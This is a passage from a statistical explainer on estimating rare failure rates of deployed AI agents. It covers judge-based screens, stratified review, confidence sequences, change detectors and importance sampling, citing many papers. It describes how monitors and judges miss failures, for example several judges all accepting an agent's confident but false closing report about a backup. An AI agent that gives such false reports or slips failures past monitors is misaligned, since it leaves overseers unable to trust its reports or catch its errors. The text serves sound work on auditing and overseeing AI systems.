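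*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a variance formula that can be used to calculate how much checking the correction would require. Reducing the uncertainty in f to the equivalent of 25 failures would require running the screen on about 490,000 episodes known to be clean, nearly five times as many as the month contains. Even if both error rates were known exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms from month to month would alone give a standard error of about 57 failures, which is worse than reading 5,000 random episodes with no screen.

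Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. The test's false-positive rate came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If two of the 32 had tested positive instead of one, the corrected prevalence would have been negative.

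The early COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem on a larger scale. About 1.5% of its tests were positive, and calibration had put the false-positive rate at 0.5%. When *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed for uncertainty in that 0.5%, the distribution of plausible prevalences gained a second peak at zero. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) points out that, however large the survey, the interval does not shrink to zero width while the test's error rates remain uncertain. Agents are a harder case because the total number of flags in the example is only 4% larger than the number of false alarms, whereas Santa Clara had about three positives for each expected false one.

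Newer estimators avoid the division by s − f. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan and Gladen's correction with *prediction-powered inference*. This method takes the share that a model judge marked positive and subtracts the judge's average error in a random hand-labelled sample. The paper proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has the smaller variance unless the judge is perfect. On human votes between pairs of chatbots, with 10% of the votes used as labels, 90% intervals on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the older correction, 0.35 to 0.44 with prediction-powered inference, and 0.27 to 0.30 with a version that weights the judge's verdicts optimally.

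But the true win rates were all close to one half, and their simulations stop at a prevalence of 10%. With 100 failures and 5,000 random labels, their formulas give a standard error of about 256 failures for Rogan and Gladen's correction and about 200 for basic prediction-powered inference, compared with 45 for ignoring the screen and counting failures among the 5,000. The optimally weighted version does better than ignoring the screen, but by less than 2%. When failures are rare, using a better formula on a random sample is therefore no substitute for choosing more carefully which episodes to read.

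### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A team that wants to find and fix failures should read the episodes that look worst. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using a monitor to rank runs for review, not to replace the review, because its precision stays low when failures are rare. The failures they study are mostly agents stopping silently before the task is done. They also found that much of the reported performance of such monitors comes from simple regularities, such as failing runs being longer. A screen that relies mainly on length can rank episodes quite well overall but still miss nearly every failure in short ones.

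Estimating the rate calls for a different allocation, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives. The variance of a stratified estimate has the form Σⱼ aⱼ/nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of readings in stratum j and aⱼ is the square of the product of the stratum's size and standard deviation. One more reading in stratum j reduces the variance by about aⱼ/nⱼ². At the best allocation this reduction is the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving a reading to a stratum with a larger reduction would lower the variance. This makes nⱼ proportional to √aⱼ, which is Neyman's rule. Replacing the variance with a worst-case error bound gives allocation proportional to stratum size, because the bound does not depend on how much outcomes vary within a stratum.

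Among flagged episodes 4% fail, so the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.196. Among unflagged ones 0.02% fail, and it is 0.014. Neyman's rule then assigns 1,094 of the 5,000 readings to flagged episodes and 3,906 to unflagged ones:

| Flagged episodes read | Unflagged episodes read | Failures found, on average | Relative standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 100 | about 4,900 (simple random sample) | 5 | 44% |
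| 1,094 | 3,906 (Neyman's rule) | 45 | 23% |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 81 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 80 | none: the count is always 80 |

The allocation that gives the most precise estimate leaves 906 flagged episodes unread, with about 36 failures among them. Reading every flagged episode and a sample of unflagged ones makes the estimate two percentage points less precise but finds almost twice as many failures, and most teams should accept that loss of precision. Reading only the flagged episodes finds nearly as many failures but provides no estimate.

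Most screens produce a score, which reviewers can use to divide the unflagged episodes further. If 15 of the 20 missed failures are among the 8,000 unflagged episodes with the highest scores, Neyman's rule assigns about 1,020 of the 3,000 unflagged readings to this group and the rest to the other 90,000 episodes. The relative standard error then falls from 25% to 18%. A team that only wanted to find failures would take all 3,000 readings from the high-scoring group. It would find between five and six of the missed failures on average, compared with two under Neyman's rule, but would learn nothing about the other 90,000 episodes.

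Tang and colleagues use a pilot to estimate the failure rate in each band of scores, and switch to Neyman's rule only if they expect it to reduce the variance by more than about 9%. In their simulations, this helped when the missed cases were concentrated in some bands and made little difference otherwise. But at least 5% of their simulated patients had the disease. Missed failures in the example are so rare that a pilot of 1,000 unflagged episodes would have an 81% chance of containing none of the 20. A team would therefore do better to rely on failures found in earlier months.

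The screen also costs money. If screening an episode costs a hundredth as much as a careful review, screening the whole log uses the budget for 1,000 of the 5,000 reviews the team could otherwise afford. Allocating the remaining 4,000 by Neyman's rule gives a relative standard error of 27%, far better than the 44% from a simple random sample. That advantage disappears when screening an episode costs about a thirtieth as much as reviewing it. A strong model that reads entire transcripts may well cost more than that, in which case a cheaper filter should come first.

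Ham and colleagues let the investigator choose, for each case, whether to use the AI judge, go straight to a person, or call in a person after seeing the AI's report. In their benchmark, this cut the cost by up to 39% compared with the cheaper of using only people and using only the AI. The savings were largest at intermediate prices for human review. They decide between two specified rates and count unchecked AI reports as evidence, so they need to know how often the judge errs. For rare failures, this brings back the difficulty with the false-positive rate.

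### A minimum chance of review

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* turns Neyman's rule into a review probability for each episode. Here v is everything known about an episode before review, including the judge's verdict, and m(v) is the predicted chance of the outcome. The outcome's standard deviation is then σ(v) = √(m(v)(1 − m(v))). The paper proves that the variance is lowest when the review probability is λσ(v), kept between a chosen minimum and 1, with λ set to use up the budget.

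Without the minimum, if a screen assigns some group of episodes a failure chance of zero, σ is zero and nobody ever reads an episode from that group. The estimate then omits any failures in the group, and reviewers never gather evidence that could correct the prediction. The minimum also limits the weights. With a minimum of 1%, no single failure can count as more than 100. A very low minimum keeps the estimate unbiased but provides little reassurance. At 0.1%, reviewers would read about 98 of the 98,000 unflagged episodes, and if all 98 were clean, the upper bound would still allow about 3,000 missed failures.

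*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) gives another reason for caution with Neyman's rule when teams check results repeatedly to decide whether an update is acceptable. The rule can give low labelling probabilities to the prompts that most limit how fast evidence accumulates, which can include prompts where the judge is almost certain of a good outcome. A rare bad outcome on one of these prompts would carry an enormous weight, and the test has to allow for it.

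The choice of review probabilities matters more for some outcomes than for others. In simulations with the *Transport-Safe* rule, reviewing every episode with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% above that of the ideal allocation. With 20,000 episodes, a two-wave procedure that estimated the allocation from a pilot was no better than equal probabilities, but with 500,000 it came within 1.8% of the ideal. In the example with 100 failures, equal probabilities give about three and a half times the variance of Neyman's rule, because failures are rare and most are in flagged episodes.

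### What agreement between judges establishes

Screens are increasingly language models, and developers often defend a screen by reporting how often it agrees with people or with other models. For rare failures, a single overall rate of agreement with people is almost meaningless. The screen in the example agrees with careful reviewers on 98.1% of episodes, which is lower than the 99.9% that a screen that never flags anything would get.

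Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) study AI agents that pass documents on to a human assessor, and prove a limit that more data cannot remove. Suppose the judges all respond to the same features of a transcript, as models with similar training may, and that whether the episode failed affects their verdicts only through those features. Their pattern of agreement is then exactly the same whether the features mark real failures or harmless episodes. For example, if every judge treats a confident closing report as proof that the backup was made, they will all accept the same false reports, and so will any judge of the same kind added later.

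The assessor's verdicts on the items passed on show how many of those were correct, but they hardly constrain how many failures the screen missed. For the example, Chang and Zhang's formula puts the screen's sensitivity between 80/98,080, or 0.08%, and 100%. A record of which judge flagged each item narrows this range if we assume that a failure one judge notices is at least as likely as other failures to be noticed by the other. Suppose two judges flagged the items, and of the 80 failures among them, judge A alone flagged 30, judge B alone flagged 20, and both flagged 30. Then the two judges together missed at least 30 × 20/30 = 20 failures. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The result is only a minimum because the counts contain no information about types of failure that neither judge can detect. The assumption fails if the judges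 specialise, for example if one looks for leaked keys and the other for deleted files.

The only way to estimate how many items the judges missed, without making assumptions about the judges, is to read a random sample of the items they passed over. Chang and Zhang show that the sample needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of judges. In their example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submitted papers, and experts accept 120 of those. The overlaps between the reviewers' nominations imply that they missed at least 150 acceptable papers. A fourth reviewer interchangeable with the others could find at most 30 of these, while having experts read a random 192 of the 800 papers not nominated should find at least 36 and would also give an estimate of the total missed. But this would use nearly all of the 200 further expert reviews in the venue's budget, and checking the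 fourth reviewer's nominations might take far fewer.

### When a judge's errors depend on the episode

A measured sensitivity and false-positive rate are averages over the episodes in the calibration sample. They may not hold for another agent, even if the judge has no idea which agent it is reading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* assumes just such a judge, whose chance of error depends only on the outcome and on features of the trajectory such as its length, and derives the error that results from carrying the Rogan–Gladen correction over. In the notation used above, with s′ and f′ for the judge's true average error rates on the new agent's episodes, the corrected rate is off, in large samples, by

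[p(s′ − s) + (1 − p)(f′ − f)]/(s − f)

When failures are rare, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the false-positive term dominates. Suppose the screen flags 1% of clean short episodes and 5% of clean long ones. If 23% of clean episodes are long, its overall false-positive rate is 1.92%. If the new agent's share is 25.5%, the overall rate rises to 2.02%, even though the screen is as accurate as before on both short and long episodes. A correction that still uses 1.92% then adds about 128 failures that never happened to the estimate.

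The paper also shows that the error can put two agents in the wrong order when the difference between their errors exceeds the real difference in their rates. In its simulated comparison of four agents, the corrected estimates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, even though the calibration error rates were exactly right. The 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and the corrected estimates put the four agents in the wrong order in all 250 attempts. The dependence on length in these simulations has some basis in real data, where three judges recognised a much smaller share of successful long trajectories than of successful short ones.

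Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not reliably help. If the judge is right 40% of the time on some kind of episode, the majority of three independent answers is right only 35% of the time. In theory, if three different judges make independent errors for any given kind of episode and outcome, the correlations between their verdicts are enough to work out each judge's accuracy and the true rate without human labels. Two judges are not enough, because their verdicts give only three observed quantities for five unknowns. But the independence is doubtful. An earlier analysis that the paper cites found substantial dependence between real judges, including two built on the same underlying model. In simulation, the average error of the label-free estimate grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as dependence increased.

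Correcting separately for each kind of episode removes the bias only if the calibration sample includes both outcomes for every kind. Where it doesn't, the paper recommends reporting a range. In one of its examples, 20% of an agent's episodes are of an uncalibrated kind, so the success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. Such a range is of little use for rare failures. If 1% of episodes are of an uncalibrated kind, the failure rate is uncertain by one percentage point, ten times the true rate of 0.1% in the example.

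The remedy is again to review a random sample of the episodes, with a known probability of review for each. The estimate starts from a predicted chance of failure for every episode. For each reviewed episode, it adds the difference between the reviewer's verdict and the prediction, divided by the review probability. On average, these additions cancel the prediction errors, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but not biased, as long as the prediction for an episode does not use that episode's verdict. In the four-agent comparison, this kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points. None of these simulations involved failures as rare as one in a thousand. In the test with dependent judges, a 10% human audit still had an average error of 0.6 to 1 percentage points. That is acceptable for a success rate near one half, but it would hide a failure rate of 0.1%.

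These methods all rely on the careful review being correct, but when failures are rare, even a few false alarms can distort the estimate. If reviewers call 0.1% of clean episodes failures, they will report about three false failures among the 3,000 unflagged episodes they read. Each counts as 32.7 failures in the estimate, so together they add about 98 when the true total is 100. A second, independent review of every apparent failure in the unflagged sample removes most of this error, and it takes little work because there are usually only three or four to check. Finding failures that the first reviewer missed would also require a second review of episodes marked clean.

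## Theory: what an estimate means when behaviour changes

The calculations so far mostly assume that an agent's failure rate stays constant. If the rate changes, a random sample still gives an estimate of the average rate over the episodes already logged. Estimating the future rate also requires an assumption about how future episodes relate to past ones.

### The logged average and the rate to come

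Suppose an agent runs 100,000 episodes a day and reviewers read 100 of them, chosen at random. For 80 days the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Then an update raises it to 1 in 500 for the last 10 days. The log holds 800 failures from before the update and 2,000 from after it. That is 2,800 in nine million episodes, or about 1 in 3,200.

The 9,000 reviews give an unbiased estimate of this average. As in the proof for the weighted estimate, only the selection of episodes is random, so the estimate is unbiased whether the failures are spread evenly over the 90 days or bunched at the end. (If the number of episodes varied from day to day, 100 reviews a day would over-represent the quiet days, and reviewers would need to weight the results.) *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* also assumes that the episodes are independent draws from one distribution, in order to treat such an estimate as the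 agent's underlying success rate.

As a forecast for day 91, 1 in 3,200 is too low by a factor of more than six. A confidence interval doesn't correct this, because it is valid for the 90-day average and doesn't account for the change in the rate. The reviewers would typically have found about three failures in 9,000 reviews, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,160, still less than half the current rate.

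*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies the software that runs an agent and checks its work. It reports an interval for the average chance that a checker accepted bad work over the logged attempts, and states that this average "is not a forecast". In the paper's simulations, a nominal 95% interval contained the logged average every time. It contained the rate in the wider population only 83% of the time when all the attempts came from one checkpoint, and 99.8% of the time when they came from 30. The figure was again 83% when the checkpoints differed a lot from one another.

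The team's own checkers are a more striking example. After the team had repaired the faults it found, the checkers accepted none of 171 deliberately spoiled files, which puts an upper bound of 2.2% on the acceptance rate. The team then spoiled files in a new way, keeping the structure but removing the content, and the same checkers accepted 14 of 60, or 23%. The change in cases alone raised the rate at least tenfold.

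In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) studies how to decide from offline tests whether to release a product change. To connect past changes to the next one, Schultzberg formally assumes that they are all independent draws from the same population, and calls this the paper's strongest assumption. For an agent's episodes, the corresponding assumption is that behaviour is stationary.

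### Short and long windows

Using only recent reviews makes the estimate more current but noisier. In the example, the last 10 days contain 1,000 reviews and an expected two failures. An estimate from these reviews is centred on the current rate, but its standard error is about 70% of that rate, and there is a 13% chance that the reviewers find no failures. An estimate from a 90-day window is much less noisy but badly out of date.

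Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, bound the total error by the sum of two terms. One is the largest difference between today's rate and the rate on any day in the window. The other is sampling error, which shrinks as the window gets longer. Suppose the rate is about 0.1%, reviewers read 100 episodes a day, and the rate can drift by at most 0.001 percentage points a day, enough to double it in 100 days. Using the standard error for the second term gives, in percentage points:

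| Window | Reviews | Largest error from drift | Standard error | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 700 | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| 29 days | 2,900 | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| 90 days | 9,000 | 0.089 | 0.033 | 0.122 |

The best window is about 29 days, and even then the possible error is nearly as large as the rate. Ten times as many reviews would shorten the best window to 14 days and cut the error only to 0.04 points. When the rate can change, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of daily reviews instead of the square root, because the best window also gets shorter, so the number of reviews in it grows more slowly than the number per day.

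Nobody knows the speed of drift in advance, so Han and colleagues choose the window from the data. Their method compares each window's average with those of all shorter windows. If the averages differ by more than sampling noise could explain, the method attributes the excess to drift within the longer window. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of apparent drift and noise. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting error is within constant and logarithmic factors of the best window's error.

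Those factors matter for rare failures. In the example with the update on day 81, the method's noise allowance at 95% confidence is about 3 percentage points for a 10-day window, or about fifteen times the current failure rate. The method would therefore detect no change and pool all 90 days. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is too loose to be useful here. The method also estimates the current rate, so using its estimate for tomorrow again requires an assumption.

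### Looking at the results repeatedly

Teams that monitor an agent update the estimate every day and may stop reviewing when it looks good enough. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at a sample size chosen beforehand, and each further look is another chance for it to miss the true value.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* measured the effect of repeated looking with 200 simulated streams of up to 3,000 episodes, computing an interval after every episode. The ordinary intervals contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of the streams. A confidence sequence did so in 99.5%, though its intervals were wider on average at the final look. The simulated agent had a constant success rate, so the ordinary intervals failed entirely because of repeated looking. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*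 that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value without limit is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals CIₜ, one for each sample size t, such that with probability at least 95% every interval contains its target θₜ. In symbols, P(θₜ ∈ CIₜ for all t ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95. This guarantee covers all sample sizes at once, whereas an ordinary interval's guarantee covers each sample size separately. Reviewers can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

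Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that a confidence sequence can stay less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size. The difference was larger in one comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, where the upper bound was 19% with a confidence sequence and 7% with an ordinary interval. The width also depends on the formula. A simple general-purpose one from Howard and colleagues gives about ±3.8 percentage points after 3,000 reviews, which is far too wide for a rate near 0.1%. Formulas that use the low variance of rare events give much narrower intervals.

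Many of these methods work like a bet. To test the claim that an agent fails in at least 0.1% of episodes, start with a capital of 1. After each clean review, multiply the capital by 0.9995/0.999, a gain of about 0.05%. After each failure, halve it. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1

so the game is fair, and at any higher rate the capital shrinks on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the capital in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Reviewers can check it after every episode and reject the claim as soon as it gets there. This takes about 6,000 clean reviews, and each failure along the way adds about 1,400.

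The rule of three corresponds to a larger bet, in which the capital is multiplied by 1/0.999 after every clean review and falls to zero after a failure. The capital reaches 20 after about 3,000 clean reviews, the same number the rule of three gives, but a single failure ends the test permanently. The smaller bet needs twice as many clean reviews because it leaves enough capital to continue after a few failures.

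If the rate has been changing, rejecting the claim that it was at least 0.1% at every review is evidence only that it was below 0.1% at some review. An agent that was very safe for 6,000 reviews and then became dangerous would pass this test, and correctly, because its rate was not at least 0.1% throughout. Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences instead estimate the average chance of failure over all the cases observed so far. They require "neither independence nor a common mean", so they remain valid while the agent changes, but this average has the same pooling problem as any other.

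Valid stopping doesn't remove the need for random selection either. Zhou and colleagues let auditors choose each case based on earlier results, and can sometimes conclude after 20 observations whether performance on some sizeable group of inputs is below a threshold. They note that cases chosen this way can't be used to test average performance.

### How long a rise goes unnoticed

After the update on day 81, 1 in 500 episodes fails. The chance that n randomly chosen episodes include no failures is 0.998ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 1,500. At 100 reviews a day, reviewers need 15 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In that time the agent runs 1.5 million episodes, and about 3,000 of them fail.

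One failure is also weak evidence of a rise. At the old rate of 1 in 10,000, the reviewers would find a failure every 100 days on average. Statisticians call the average time to a false alarm the *average run length*, so a team that raised the alarm at every failure would have an average run length of 100 days. The team can make false alarms rarer only by waiting for more evidence.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) turns the betting game into an alarm of this kind. In one version, a new bet of 1 starts at every review, and the alarm goes off when the bets' combined value reaches a set level. If the bets are on the failure rate rising from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, each failure multiplies every running bet by 20 and each clean review shrinks it by about 0.2%. An alarm level of 36,500 then guarantees an average run length of at least 36,500 reviews, or one year, as long as the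 rate stays at or below 1 in 10,000.

In a long stretch without reviewed failures, the total settles at about 525, because new bets replace what the old ones lose. A reviewed failure raises it to about 10,500, after which it declines. A second within about 11 days raises it past 36,500, so in this example the detector in effect goes off when two reviewed failures occur that close together. After the update, the first reviewed failure comes after 5 days on average, and the detector goes off after about 11 days on average, by which time there have been over 2,000 failures.

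A better detector would not shorten the delay much. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the shortest possible delay for a long average run length, even when the old and new rates are known in advance. This delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average run length, divided by a measure of how much information each observation provides about the change. In the example, each tenfold increase in the average run length adds roughly six days to the delay. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the delay for broader classes of data, under suitable assumptions. To detect the rise much sooner, a team needs more reviews or more informative ones.

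A detector can easily do worse than this. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) sensibly argues that an alarm should ignore harmless changes, and monitors the model's error rate with confidence sequences. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tracks a measure of harm, the average risk over all time steps so far. An average over all time reacts slowly after a long good period. If the alarm level is an average of 1 in 1,000, the average in the example doesn't cross it until 72 days after the update, even if reviewers read every episode. By then there have been about 14,400 failures. If the good period had lasted a year instead of 80 days, the alarm would have taken 329 days. The e-detector avoids this problem because a bet that starts on day 81 has no losses from the first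 80 days to make up.

### Change within a long episode

The failure rate can also change during an episode. Suppose 0.2% of two-hour runs fail and a company wants to give the agent 40-hour tasks. If the hazard is constant, a 40-hour run is equivalent to 20 two-hour runs, and the chance that it fails is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or 3.9%.

If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the accumulated hazard grows with the square of the time. A run 20 times as long then accumulates 400 times as much hazard, and the chance of failure is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or 55%. Other shapes fit the same two-hour result:

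| How the hazard changes during a run | Hazard accumulated by 40 hours, relative to 2 hours | Runs that fail by 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls with the square root of elapsed time | 4.5 times | 0.9% |
| Stays constant | 20 times | 3.9% |
| Grows in proportion to elapsed time | 400 times | 55% |
| Grows with the square of elapsed time | 8,000 times | nearly all |

The two-hour runs give some information about how the hazard changes over time. If it is constant, half of the failures should come in the second hour, and if it grows in proportion to elapsed time, three-quarters should. But telling these apart with 80% reliability takes about 23 failures, which means reading about 11,500 runs if 0.2% of runs fail. Even then, the reviewers would know the hazard's shape only for the first two hours. A hazard that is flat for two hours can still rise at hour ten, for example when the agent's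 history no longer fits in its working memory.

A few full-length runs are much more informative. If 55% of 40-hour runs failed, the chance of four runs without a failure would be only 4%. Those four runs take 160 hours of agent time, compared with 23,000 for the 11,500 short ones. To bring the upper bound down to the 3.9% that a constant hazard predicts, the company would need about 75 clean runs. The short runs establish only a minimum failure rate for long runs, which is 0.2% if the first two hours of a long task are like a short one.

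### Which methods need a frozen agent

The methods differ in what has to stay the same while the data come in:

| Method | What it gives | What has to stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of a finished log | Average rate over the log | Nothing |
| Confidence sequence for a running average | Average rate to date | Nothing |
| Confidence sequence for one underlying rate | That rate | The agent and the distribution of its tasks |
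| Rolling window | Current rate | Nothing, but it works well only if changes are slow or far apart |
| Change detector | An alarm when the rate leaves its old level | The old level, until the change |
| Conversion from short runs to long ones | Rate for longer runs | The agent and the assumed shape of the hazard |

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* uses a confidence sequence that assumes a single underlying rate. The paper limits its guarantee to a frozen agent on independently drawn tasks. It excludes updates to the agent, mixtures of agents, clusters of related tasks, and sampling without replacement from a small benchmark. At least one of these exclusions applies to most deployed agents.

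Change detectors need a stable baseline, which may not exist. In the simplest model in *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), the data follow one distribution before the change and another after it. The paper suggests that a language model's behaviour may keep shifting after the change, and it cites work on groups of agents for which a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn or drift.

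An agent that edits its own prompts and tools is a difficult case because its updates alter the data by which people judge it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, observes that most guarantees in learning theory assume a stream of tasks and an evaluator that don't depend on the learner. When that assumption fails, the bound may still hold, and some results show that repeated updating can stabilise if each update shifts the data only slightly. But the theorem is no longer a reason to believe the bound. Similarly, a failure rate measured before an update may well still be right afterwards, but we can't determine that from the old sample.

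### Assumptions and checks that restore a bound

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can by itself bound the failures of a system whose behaviour changes only after the assessment ends. A bound on future failures therefore needs an assumption about how behaviour can change, or checks that continue during use.

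The simplest assumption is a limit on how fast the failure rate can change. If 3,000 reviews that found no failures bound last month's rate at 0.1%, and the rate can't move by more than 0.001 percentage points a day, the next month's average is at most 0.13%. This limit is hard to justify because an update can change the rate overnight, but it is more plausible for gradual changes in use between updates.

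Another option is to assume that only the mix of tasks changes. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, 0.8% of database episodes and about 0.01% of the others failed, for a total of 500 failures per million episodes. If database work grows from 5% to 20% of episodes and the failure rate for each kind of task stays the same, the company should expect about 1,680 failures per million. This forecast uses the same reviews but is more than three times the estimate for the logged episodes. It will be too low if the new database tasks are harder than the old ones.

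A weaker assumption is that the new conditions are no worse than the old. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this assumption to a self-driving car that has been tested in winter and will now drive in summer with the same software. The assessor is 80% confident beforehand that the chance of failure per driving scenario is below 1 in 10,000 in each season. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because hazardous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The method then finds the lowest confidence that any prior belief consistent with these statements would give.

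With 200 clean summer scenarios alone, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, roughly as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds very little, because the assessor is only 90% sure that it is relevant. The assumption would be harder to defend for an agent with a new model, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work.

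Extrapolating a trend is riskier. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers forecasts of self-driving cars' disengagements per mile, based on the trend so far. It recommends them for planning but not for safety claims. A rate that has halved every month may not halve again after the next release.

A team can also make a claim about fewer future episodes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that combines staged deployment with bounds on failure-free operation over a limited future period. A simple version needs only that past and future episodes be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same episodes is equally likely. If there is a failure among 3,000 past episodes and the next 157, the chance that it falls in the last 157 is 157/3,157,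 just under 5%. A team that waits for 3,000 episodes without a failure and then predicts that the next 157 will also have none will therefore be wrong at most 5% of the time. If those 157 have no failures, the next stage can be slightly larger. However, 157 episodes is very few for an agent that runs 100,000 a day.

Continued random review gives a bound on the number of failures without any assumption about the failure rate. If reviewers read 1 in 1,000 episodes, the chance that they miss 3,000 failures in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%. This is true whether the rate is 1 in 10,000, when 3,000 failures take 300 days, or 1 in 50, when they take a day and a half, and even if the rate changes every hour. If the company stops the agent at the first failure that reviewers find, there is a 95% chance that it will have failed no more than about 3,000 times, plus any failures that happen while the reviewers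 are catching up. This again assumes random selection and reviewers who recognise every failure they read.

Staged release is valuable because the figure of 3,000 depends only on the share of episodes that people review. If a new version starts with 1,000 episodes a day and reviewers read 100 of them, the same calculation gives 29 failures instead of 3,000. Singh also considers monitoring that continues during use, where the system permanently loses permission to operate once there is enough evidence against it. The number of failures above a reference rate then grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, whatever the system does.

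Checks have to continue even where everything seems fine. Schultzberg shows how easily they stop when a company releases changes based on offline tests alone, because it no longer measures how those changes affect users. If the tests stop predicting real outcomes, the remaining data can look the same as before. The remedy is to keep running experiments on a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise be released without one.

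A coarse screen can make continued review much more efficient, as long as it keeps recognising failures. The screen in the earlier example flags 2,000 of 100,000 episodes, including 80% of the failures. If all 100 daily reviews go to randomly chosen flagged episodes, each failure has a 4% chance of review, and about 75 failures are enough for a 95% chance of catching one. But an update may bring a new kind of failure that the screen never flags, and reviewers would then never catch one, however many occurred. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns more generally that a monitoring measure detects a change fast if it matches that change, but may have almost no power if it is poorly matched. Dividing the reviews equally between flagged and unflagged episodes raises the 75 to about 150, but it also gives reviewers a 95% chance of catching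 a kind of failure that the screen misses once about 5,900 such failures have occurred.

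## Experiments: making rare failures common and correcting for it

Reviewers of a log have to wait for failures to happen. Testers who run the agent themselves can put it in situations where it is likely to fail, or alter it so that it fails more often. The failure rate in such a test is far too high as an estimate of the agent's normal rate, but the testers can correct it if they know how much more likely they made each episode.

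### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of an episode x in normal use, and let h(x) be 1 if x fails and 0 otherwise. Testers draw episodes from another distribution q, called the *proposal*, in which failures are common. Since p(x)h(x) equals q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x), averaging over either distribution gives the same result:

failure rate = E_p[h(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) × h(x)]

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. It corresponds to one divided by the inclusion probability in the weighted estimate, but here testers generate new episodes instead of selecting logged ones.

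Suppose an agent deletes data only when a backup has failed, and a backup fails in 1 in 1,000 episodes. Testers stage a failed backup in 500 of 1,000 test episodes, and the agent deletes data in 50 of those 500.

- Weight of an episode with a failed backup: 0.001/0.5 = 0.002
- Estimated failure rate: 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The standard error is about 13% of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need over half a million episodes to match that.

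Like the weighted estimate, this one is unbiased if every episode that can fail has some chance of being drawn, but a few large weights can make it unstable. If the agent also deleted data in one of the 500 episodes with a working backup, that episode would have a weight of about 2, and the estimate would rise from 0.01% to 0.21%. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in normal use, so every weight would equal the failure rate. Constructing it requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods approximate it.

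### Learning from agents that fail more often

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind used importance sampling on simulated agents. One agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. After training for 300,000 episodes, the median humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes.

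The team trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples of failure, so the team used episodes from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often during training.

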